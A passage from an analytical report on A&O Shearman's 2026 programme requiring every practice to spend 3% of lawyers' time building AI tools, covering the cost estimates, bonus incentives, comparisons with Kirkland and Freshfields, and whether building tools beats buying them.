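The programme also requires every practice to take part. The 2025 agents covered four kinds of work, and Legal IT Insider reported at the time that the firm planned to add more. Some practices have more suitable work than others. Merger filings suit AI because the same rules apply to deal after deal, but a team that handles a few very different lawsuits each year may struggle to find enough useful tools to build.

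Wakeling said the firm designs each AI product with the client. If clients pay for some of the design work, the firm does not lose income on those hours. The firm also said that qualified lawyers remain responsible for all legal advice, whether or not they used AI, and that internal committees oversee how its offices and practices use the technology.

### Where the $1.1bn comes from

Spread evenly over five years, $1.1bn is $220m a year, or about 6% of the $3.7bn revenue A&O Shearman reported for the year to April 2026.

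LawFuel estimated the value of the lawyers' time from the same revenue figure. If 3% of the time brings in 3% of the revenue, that time is worth $111m a year, or $555m over five years. This is just over half of the $1.1bn, leaving $545m, or $109m a year, for everything else.

That would be a lot to spend on staff and software. At $300,000 a person, $109m would pay for more than 360 engineers and other specialists, 12 times the size of Wakeling's team in 2025. The firm may be planning to hire on that scale, but Chronicle.lu's account of the announcement mentions no such plan. It seems more likely that the firm valued the time at well over $555m.

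It could have done so in several ways. The table adds three assumptions one after another, using invented percentages.

| Assumption | Lawyers' time over five years | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue stays at $3.7bn | $555m | $545m |
| Revenue instead grows 5% a year after the first year | $613m | $487m |
| The firm also counts unbilled time, and lawyers work five hours for every four they bill | $767m | $333m |
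| The firm values each hour at its full price, and clients pay 85% of that on average | $902m | $198m |

The last assumption matters because revenue includes only what clients pay, after discounts and written-off time. A firm could instead use its full hourly rates to show how much it was giving up.

Practices may also spend more than 3% of their time, since that is a minimum. If revenue stayed level and each hour were valued at what clients pay for it now, about 6% of lawyers' time would account for the whole $1.1bn.

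LawFuel pointed out that the firm has not said how much of the $1.1bn is cash. The last row of the table would leave about $40m a year for cash spending and the first row $109m, so the headline figure is a poor guide to how much the firm will pay for engineers, software and computing.

### What the time costs the firm

LawFuel called the 3% "real revenue forgone", which is true only of hours the lawyers would otherwise have billed. A practice with too little client work could build tools in its spare time without losing revenue, but a busy one would have to turn work away, hire more lawyers or ask its existing lawyers to work longer.

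AI could free some of the time. Harvey claims that staff save two to three hours a week. Over 46 working weeks, that would be about 90 to 140 hours per lawyer, more than the 60 hours in the example, and the firm would be reinvesting time that its earlier tools had saved. But Harvey's claim is poorly supported, and the firm could have used any saved hours for paid work.

Some of the lawyer time is probably not new either. Around the end of 2025, A&O Shearman said it had already invested "a significant amount of lawyer time" in developing its tools. If practices had already been spending 1% of their time on this, the programme would add only 2%, worth $370m over five years assuming flat revenue. The firm has not said how much time it spent in earlier years, so outsiders cannot tell how much the programme adds.

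If hours spent building tools did not count towards the bonus target, an associate who spent 60 hours on them would have to work 2,060 hours instead of 2,000 to earn the same bonus. The 2024 policy gave US associates some credit for "investment hours", which included training and personal development. It is unclear whether time spent building AI tools earns the same credit or counts in full.

### AI use in bonuses and reviews

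Since the summer of 2026, A&O Shearman has reportedly considered AI use in bonuses and performance reviews, and given weight to work that colleagues can reuse. The formula does not seem to be public. It makes sense to reward reusable work more, because an associate who writes reliable instructions for checking transfer clauses in loan agreements can save time for every colleague who uses them, while one who asks Harvey to summarise a document saves only their own time.

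Other professional firms introduced similar incentives at about the same time:

- **Simmons & Simmons:** The law firm began to recognise "meaningful" use of generative AI in bonuses, according to Cox (2026), in *Simmons brings in new bonus scheme to reward ‘meaningful’ use*.
- **CMS:** The law firm offered associates and business services staff up to £5,000 for using AI, along with opportunities to develop technology themselves, according to Peacock (2026), in *CMS becomes latest firm to incentivise AI usage with new internal bonus*.
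- **KPMG:** The accountancy group was already tracking how staff used tools such as Microsoft Copilot. It planned to assess them in their 2026 reviews on how well they had met its AI objectives, according to Bloomberg's *KPMG Staff to Be Rated on AI Usage in Yearly Performance Reviews*.

People may use AI just to be counted. A scheme at Shoosmiths, a UK law firm, was especially open to this. In 2025 the firm promised staff a £1m bonus pot if they sent a million prompts to Microsoft Copilot in a year, according to City AM's *City law firm Shoosmiths invests extra £1m in firm’s bonus pot*. Each prompt was in effect worth £1 to the pot, however useful it was, so a lawyer who needed five attempts to get a good answer contributed more than one who got it first time.

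Staff reached the target four months early, but the target may have been too low, so this doesn't prove that they were padding the count. Shoosmiths has since added another £1m to the pot and started an accreditation programme, with more emphasis on how well staff use AI. Counting prompts may be a reasonable way to get people to try a new tool, but it is a poor way to reward them once most use it.

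A&O Shearman's weighting of reusable work partly addresses the same worry, because it is harder to write something colleagues choose to use than to send a pointless prompt. But if the firm counts what lawyers submit, it might end up with 50 slightly different sets of instructions for the same task. Counting how often colleagues return to each one would be better, although it would still favour lawyers in large practices, who have more colleagues to use their work.

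The 3% target has a similar weakness, because tracking hours does not show whether a practice has built anything useful. A practice could log all 6,000 hours on a tool that no client wants. The firm could also track use of the finished tools and the errors that lawyers find in them, but it does not appear to have said whether it will.

According to the firm's latest figures, nearly all its partners and lawyers used its AI tools in September 2026. By then, AI use reportedly counted in bonuses and reviews, so some people may have opened a tool mainly to be seen using it.

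### How far "in-house" fits

The firm calls the programme "lawyer-led", which is more accurate than "in-house". Its lawyers supply the legal knowledge and, as time, most of the investment. They also know which tasks are worth automating. When A&O Shearman announced the 2025 agents, James Webber, an antitrust partner, described feeling, "usually around 3am", that there had to be a quicker way to do the work.

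But the firm does not build everything itself. ContractMatrix runs on technology from Harvey and Microsoft, and the firm's lawyers were still using Harvey itself in September 2026. So a tool can contain the firm's own legal content while its software and language model come from other companies.

The difference affects who profits from the lawyers' work, even if they spend the same number of hours on it. Suppose the tax practice spends its 3% on a playbook for a new tax rule. If the firm puts the playbook into ContractMatrix, it owns the application and can set the price. If it builds an agent with Harvey on the terms announced in 2025, the two companies share the revenue.

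Individual offices have developed tools too. Patrick Mischo, who runs the Luxembourg office, named three that already help clients: FundsFlow DocMaker, Boards by A&O Shearman and AI Classifier. The programme could produce many more of these small, specialised tools. That would suit lawyers who know one field well, but someone would have to keep every tool up to date as the law changed. If maintenance counts towards the 3%, it will leave less of that time each year for building new tools.

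### The future role of Harvey and Microsoft

There is no sign that the firm intends to drop either supplier. In *Setting a precedent*, a sponsored Microsoft article of August 2024, Wakeling called Microsoft the "common infrastructure of delivery" for tools that the firm provides to clients. In a separate Microsoft feature, he said he expected a "very long-term partnership". Both statements predate the programme and appeared in Microsoft's publicity, but they fit the firm's reliance on Microsoft for computing power and data storage.

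The relationship with Harvey was also active in 2026. Harvey's *Why AI is No Longer Optional in Legal Work* (2026) features Wakeling and Emma Dowden, the chief operating officer of Burges Salmon, at the company's London forum. They discussed how law firms had moved from isolated uses of AI to firm-wide changes.

Chronicle.lu's account of the November announcement describes no specific role for Harvey or Microsoft in the new programme. It is therefore unclear whether practices will build their tools with ContractMatrix, Harvey or something new, and how much of the $1.1bn will go to suppliers.

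The firm has good reason to keep its options open, because the programme is due to run until 2031 and the firm's supplier, Harvey, is also helping a competitor, Latham & Watkins. Lewallen reported Harvey's project with Latham nine days before A&O Shearman's announcement.

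## Why did the firm turn to tools built by its own lawyers?

A&O Shearman said in November 2026 that it had tried different approaches for four years and found that AI had "the most meaningful impact" when legal teams put their expertise into systems for a particular area of law, Harris-Davison reported. According to Chronicle.lu, the firm also said such specialist tools were worth more to clients than generic AI.

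Suppose a company is buying a business and its lawyers ask a general assistant about the limit on the seller's liability. The assistant can report that the draft contract sets the limit at 10% of the price. A tool built by the firm's own deal lawyers could add that sellers in the firm's recent deals of that size accepted 20% to 30%. A general model probably lacks this information because most such contracts are private.

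David Wakeling had made a similar argument in 2025, when he told Legal IT Insider that the firm was "sitting on an astonishing level of subject matter expertise" and that technology companies would struggle to use such knowledge without a law firm as a partner. This is also an argument against constantly switching to the newest model, because rivals can soon license the same one, whereas they have no access to the firm's record of past deals.

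The reasoning is sound, but the firm has not published the trials behind it. The firm also sells specialist tools, so it benefits if clients believe those tools are better. "Generic AI" has changed a great deal in four years, so a comparison from 2023 would be a poor guide to the general products on sale in late 2026.

### Rivals had the same software

Allen & Overy's early start with Harvey gave it an advantage over most competitors, but that advantage has largely gone. For instance, Ashurst gave Harvey to all of its more than 4,000 lawyers and business staff.

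*Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?* (Ambrogi, 2026) reported an International Legal Technology Association survey of more than 500 firms. Among firms with at least 700 lawyers, 84% were using or exploring Harvey and 88% Microsoft 365 Copilot. In Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026), all 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that gave details of their technology said they had used AI designed for legal work in 2025.

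Both surveys probably overstate how far the tools had spread. "Exploring" can mean a short trial. Firms in the Bloomberg Law survey could choose which questions to answer, so some without legal AI may have skipped the question about it. Still, a large firm could no longer expect to impress a client just by having Harvey.

The Thomson Reuters article *The AI Law Professor* drew a similar lesson from another firm's decision to build its own platform. It argues that a firm shows where it thinks the advantage lies when it chooses to own a platform instead of licensing the tools its competitors use. Thomson Reuters sells legal AI to law firms, so the argument does not obviously serve its interests.

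Harvey's spread explains the timing less well. It already had 235 customers by the end of 2024, so its spread could explain a change of strategy that year as easily as one in 2026. Firms can also get very different results from the same software, as the Chambers survey of associates found with Harvey, so A&O Shearman could have tried to stay ahead through better training alone.

The firm has not publicly said that it turned to its own lawyers' tools because other firms now use Harvey too. Its global managing partner, Hervé Ekué, said only that AI "sharpens how we compete". It would be awkward for the firm to say that Harvey no longer sets a firm apart, because the two companies share revenue from the agents they announced in 2025.

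### The makers of general models entered legal work

Microsoft launched Copilot for Legal on 15 October 2026, three weeks before A&O Shearman's announcement. *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) counts it as the fourth legal product from a major AI company in five months, after Anthropic's in May, Google's in August and OpenAI's in September. OpenAI's product, Astra for Law, is a configuration of its GPT-6 model for legal research (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*). Anthropic added more legal features and connections to other software on 28 October (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing artifacts for legal work with Claude*).

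Microsoft, which hosts ContractMatrix, now offers Copilot customers worldwide a product that does much of the same work. It can draft from a firm's approved precedents, check a contract against a playbook and propose tracked changes in Word.

There is little evidence yet on how good Microsoft's version is. The company said that more than 1,800 people had used an early release since April and kept about seven in ten of its nearly 100,000 edits. That is light use, at roughly 55 edits a person in six months. A lawyer can also keep an edit that later turns out to be wrong. Microsoft published no results from an independent legal test.

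Microsoft's product, however good it is, gives A&O Shearman a reason to concentrate on legal content, because Microsoft supplies the drafting functions but each customer has to supply its own precedents and playbooks. A firm with better precedents and playbooks should get better drafts, whoever makes the software.

But the same launches could justify the opposite decision. If a general product can now do most of the job, a firm might buy it and save its lawyers' time. Most of the launches also probably came too late to have caused the programme. Partners had to agree to it, and a five-year commitment from every practice probably took months to plan. Anthropic's product in May could have influenced the decision, but Microsoft's in October probably only confirmed it.

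A&O Shearman came close to giving this explanation in its announcement, which contrasted specialist tools with generic AI. The published accounts do not quote the firm mentioning any of the four products.

### Clients wanted some of the savings

Clients were asking for lower prices long before 2022, and AI became a new reason to ask. Bloomberg Law's survey report described clients looking for cost savings to match the time AI saves. They also want to know more about the technology. According to Harvey's account of a talk by Wakeling and Emma Dowden of Burges Salmon, clients had begun to ask how firms used AI rather than whether they did.

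The firm has partly endorsed this explanation. It gave lower costs and greater efficiency among the programme's aims.

Client pressure is a good reason for the firm to use AI but a weaker reason to build its own tools, because bought tools like Harvey or Copilot could also cut the time a job takes. Building helps with price only if the firm's own tools save more time than bought ones, or if clients will pay for something they can't get elsewhere.

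Firms also dispute that faster work should mean lower fees. Gerrit Beckhaus, who helps to run the technology lab at the London-based firm Freshfields, told Legal Business in *‘A glimpse into the future’* that this was "comparing apples with oranges", because the client now gets a different product. Lawyers checking a business for a buyer used to leave out many documents because reading them all cost too much. With AI they can cover far more and may find more risks. Beckhaus accepted that some clients might choose a narrower review for a lower fee.

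A client worried about hidden liabilities may well pay as much for a review of 5,000 contracts as it used to pay for 500, but a client that only needed the 500 will expect a discount.

### Sales, rivals and training

ContractMatrix was already earning money, and the firm mentioned the ninefold rise in demand for its AI services when it announced the programme. But sales alone can't justify the programme's cost, which averages $220m a year. Press reports put ContractMatrix's revenue in the tens of millions of dollars. Even at $99m, that revenue would have to more than double to match the cost, before any payments to suppliers. Most of the return would have to come from legal work that the firm does faster, does better or would not otherwise have won.

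Rivals' programmes may also have influenced the firm. Freshfields announced its partnership with Anthropic in April 2026, and the US firm Kirkland & Ellis followed in May with a plan to spend $500m. In June, Shoosmiths launched Project Apollo, a contract review tool it had developed with Microsoft over a year using its own lawyers' knowledge, according to Harris-Davison (2026), in *City law firm Shoosmiths launches Microsoft-led AI tool for junior lawyers*. By including the value of its lawyers' time, A&O Shearman could announce a figure more than twice Kirkland's.

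In 2025, about a year before the Freshfields and Kirkland announcements, Wakeling told Legal IT Insider that the firm could start "scaling on a decentralised basis and that is where we are looking next". Competition may therefore explain the date and the size of the headline figure better than it explains the decision to involve every practice. Ekué said the firm intended to be "the firm that leads", but the published accounts do not describe the programme as a response to anyone.

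The firm said the programme reflected a change in "how the firm trains its people", a reason that has attracted less attention. Associates have traditionally learned by drafting and reviewing documents, and AI now does some of that for them. Writing a playbook could replace part of that training, because an associate has to explain why the firm would accept one clause and refuse another. Shoosmiths' chief executive, David Jackson, made a similar case for Project Apollo, which shows junior lawyers why it suggests a change as well as what to change.

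A&O Shearman has said little so far about how this would work. If practice heads give the work of building tools mainly to senior lawyers, associates will learn less from it.

### How Kirkland and Freshfields went about it

Kirkland is paying for its own AI platform mainly in cash. The firm, which has the highest revenue of any law firm ($10.6bn in 2025), confirmed that it had set aside $500m for the platform (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). It expected to spend about $100m in 2026 and "hundreds of millions more" over the next four years, according to Global Legal Post's *Kirkland to invest $500m building own AI platform*. Kirkland will own the technology, or have the right to, and the outside companies that help build it can't sell it to anyone else.

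Kirkland has also hired on a scale that A&O Shearman has avoided. Bloomberg Law's *Kirkland’s $500 Million AI Gambit Requires a Cast of Hundreds* (2026) reported that Kirkland's AI and innovation team had more than 180 engineers and data scientists, and that the firm was advertising nearly 40 more jobs. One was for a director whose duties included running clusters of the specialised chips that AI models use.

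More than 250 Kirkland lawyers were helping too, about 100 of them equity partners. One of the platform's first tools, developed with the data company Palantir, helps with the legal work of setting up private investment funds. Kirkland wants it to give lawyers across the firm access to senior partners' expertise, according to Private Equity Wire. A&O Shearman's reliance on its lawyers' knowledge is therefore not unusual, but it differs in the form of payment and the demand on every practice.

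On 23 April 2026, Freshfields (2026) announced a multi-year agreement with Anthropic to develop legal applications and agents together. The agreement also gives Freshfields early access to Anthropic's future models. Freshfields had already given 5,700 employees access to Anthropic's model, Claude, through its own platform, which also offers Google's Gemini and other models.

Anthropic is also a client of Freshfields. Over the following 12 months, the two legal teams planned to design new ways of working and use them on Anthropic's legal business. This lets Freshfields test the methods on a real client, but Anthropic is unusually willing to try them, and a bank's legal department may be slower to accept them.

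| | Kirkland & Ellis | Freshfields | A&O Shearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 5 November 2026 |
| Commitment | $500m, about $100m of it in 2026 | Multi-year; amount undisclosed | $1.1bn over five years, mostly lawyers' time |
| Builders | Its own engineers, outside companies and more than 250 lawyers | The firm's lab and Anthropic | Lawyers in every practice |
| Sale to other law firms | Emphasises exclusivity | Possible later | Already planned for some tools |
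| Choice of AI model | Can replace the underlying model | Staff choose from several | Not stated for the new programme |

The headline figures are hard to compare. LawFuel described Kirkland's $500m as cash, so it probably excludes the time of those 250 lawyers. If each spent 100 hours a year on the platform, at an assumed $1,500 an hour, counting their time as A&O Shearman does could have added $37.5m a year to Kirkland's total.

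Kirkland can also afford the cash more easily. Its $100m of cash spending for 2026 is about 1% of its 2025 revenue. The same sum would be 2.7% of A&O Shearman's revenue and about 6% of its profit before tax. A&O Shearman's partners may find it easier to approve giving lawyers' time than spending that much cash, although the firm has not given this as a reason. But if the lawyers are fully booked, the firm would lose about $111m a year in fees by LawFuel's method, which is more than Kirkland's cash spending for 2026.

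None of the three firms has shown that its approach pays. Kirkland did not give Bloomberg Law a target for its return or say what would make it reconsider if similar AI became widely available. Freshfields couldn't estimate its overall return from the Google technology it uses, according to Global Legal Post's *Freshfields seeks to ‘co-innovate at pace’ with Anthropic partnership*. Freshfields' chief innovation officer, Gil Perez, said of that calculation, "I don't think anybody has the answer to it." The rivals' spending shows that several well-informed firms believe in building AI tools, but they may also be copying one another.

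### The case for buying instead

A firm that builds a tool has to maintain it, because laws change, lawyers find errors, and suppliers replace the underlying models. Suppose a practice has 6,000 hours a year to build and maintain tools, and each tool takes 1,500 hours to build and 300 hours a year to maintain. In the first year, the practice could build four tools. By the fifth year, maintenance would take nearly 60% of its hours, leaving enough time to build fewer than two new tools.

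A vendor can spread the cost of maintaining its software over thousands of customers, but it can't update a firm's private playbooks. The firm's lawyers would have to keep their templates and guidance up to date even without AI. When a firm builds on a vendor's software, as A&O Shearman does with ContractMatrix, its lawyers mainly have to maintain the legal content. The firm could also retire tools that few people use, though practice groups may be reluctant to drop something they spent a year on.

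Lawyers are not trained to design software either. They may not think about what happens when two people edit the same file, or when a document arrives in an unexpected format. A&O Shearman's AI team had 30 people in 2025, far fewer than Kirkland's. If every practice starts building, those specialists could become a bottleneck. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, a large law firm, has already had this problem with AI generally. Its chief information officer, Dan Surowiec, told Bloomberg Law that lawyers were eager to use the tools, but that the firm's limited capacity to vet them and provide training slowed adoption.

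New software makes some of this easier. Law Gazette reported that "vibe-coding", in which people describe a program in ordinary language and AI writes the code, had arrived in the legal sector. A tax lawyer could use it to turn a checklist into a working prototype in an afternoon. Someone would still have to check the prototype's security before the firm trusted it with client documents, so vibe-coding would reduce the need for specialists more at the start of a project than at the end.

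Lawyers' willingness to build tools may matter as much as their skill. LawFuel pointed out that the firm is asking lawyers to build technology that could eventually make many of them unnecessary. An associate who fears this has little reason to hand over their best methods. But Francesca Bennetts, the MIG partner, said in A&O Shearman's article on AI leadership that "previous sceptics" became advocates once they saw what the tools could do. Both reactions are likely in a firm with nearly 4,000 lawyers, and the new bonus rules may help win over the doubters.

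The lost fees are the easiest cost to estimate. If lawyers spend 3% of their time building tools, they have to get about 3.1% more from each remaining hour to make up the loss. That seems achievable. For example, if lawyers spend a tenth of their time reviewing contracts, a tool that cut that time by 30% would save roughly enough.

But a bought tool might have saved much of the same time. The programme is justified on these grounds only if the firm's own tools save about 3% more than the best products it could buy, and the firm sells the hours it frees or uses them on fixed-fee work. A company would normally want to compare the two options before deciding to build. A&O Shearman may have done so privately during its four years of trials.

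Someone has to pay for the time lawyers spend building tools. City AM reported in June 2026 that lawyers for Andrew Gerrie, the former chief executive of the cosmetics company Lush, were raising their fees before a trial, partly because senior lawyers had to train an AI model they were developing. The client was to bear the cost in that case, whereas at A&O Shearman it will fall mostly on the partners. Buying tools is also expensive, and Law360's *As Law Firms Race To Adopt AI, Cost Concerns Grow* described firms struggling to find cost-effective uses for high-priced legal technology.

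The strongest argument for buying may be speed. Harvey was already drafting with GPT-6 Astra by 23 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Customers get such upgrades without developing them. Buying also seems more flexible than a five-year programme. Bloomberg Law found that many firms were signing contracts for only one year to keep their options open while the market moved so fast.

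The comparison is a little unfair, because A&O Shearman has committed its lawyers' hours without tying itself to a particular product. A practice could build tools with one supplier in 2027 and another in 2029. ContractMatrix also uses Harvey's technology, so it may improve when Harvey adopts a better model.

How useful the firm's work remains after a new model arrives depends on what its lawyers build. A tool that splits long contracts into sections because the current model can't read them whole would lose its purpose once a newer model could. A playbook that records which liability limits clients will accept remains useful, and a better model may apply it more accurately. This is the best reply to the argument about speed, and it suggests that lawyers should spend most of their 3% on legal content and as little as possible on working around a model's weaknesses.

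Buying still makes more sense for tasks that are much the same at every firm, such as translation, summaries and general legal research. Rich Taylor, chief information and innovation officer at the US firm WilmerHale, told Bloomberg Law that firms should pick out high-value work and build their particular skills into it, without "a sprawling AI strategy". A&O Shearman already buys Harvey for general use. The firm's specialist tools fit Taylor's advice, but a requirement for every practice to build tools is harder to reconcile with it.

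### Did anything change in 2026?

A&O Shearman's lawyers were shaping its tools well before November 2026. They had already done so with MarginMatrix, ContractMatrix and the 2025 agents.

The firm had published the argument for its 2026 programme almost a year earlier. In an article on AI leadership from around the end of 2025, it called ContractMatrix Vantage "another lawyer-led tool" and said lawyers had designed and tested the tool's functions. In the same article, Bennetts contrasted the firm's products with "generic generative AI".

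The firm had used both bought software and its own tools since 2023, and its lawyers were still using Harvey when it announced the programme. This counts against the explanation that it relied on bought software until 2026 and then lost faith in it.

Previously, MIG worked with lawyers around the firm to find good uses for AI, and a practice with no suitable idea could leave the work to others. Under the 3% target, every practice has to take part, and building the tools will take up the equivalent of about 120 full-time lawyers.

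A busy partner who volunteers to work on a tool gives up fees today for a benefit that may come in three years, possibly to someone else's practice. The obligation applies to everyone, so no practice can leave the work to the rest. But it also removes a useful check, because a practice that has to fill its hours may go ahead with a weak idea that MIG could have turned down.
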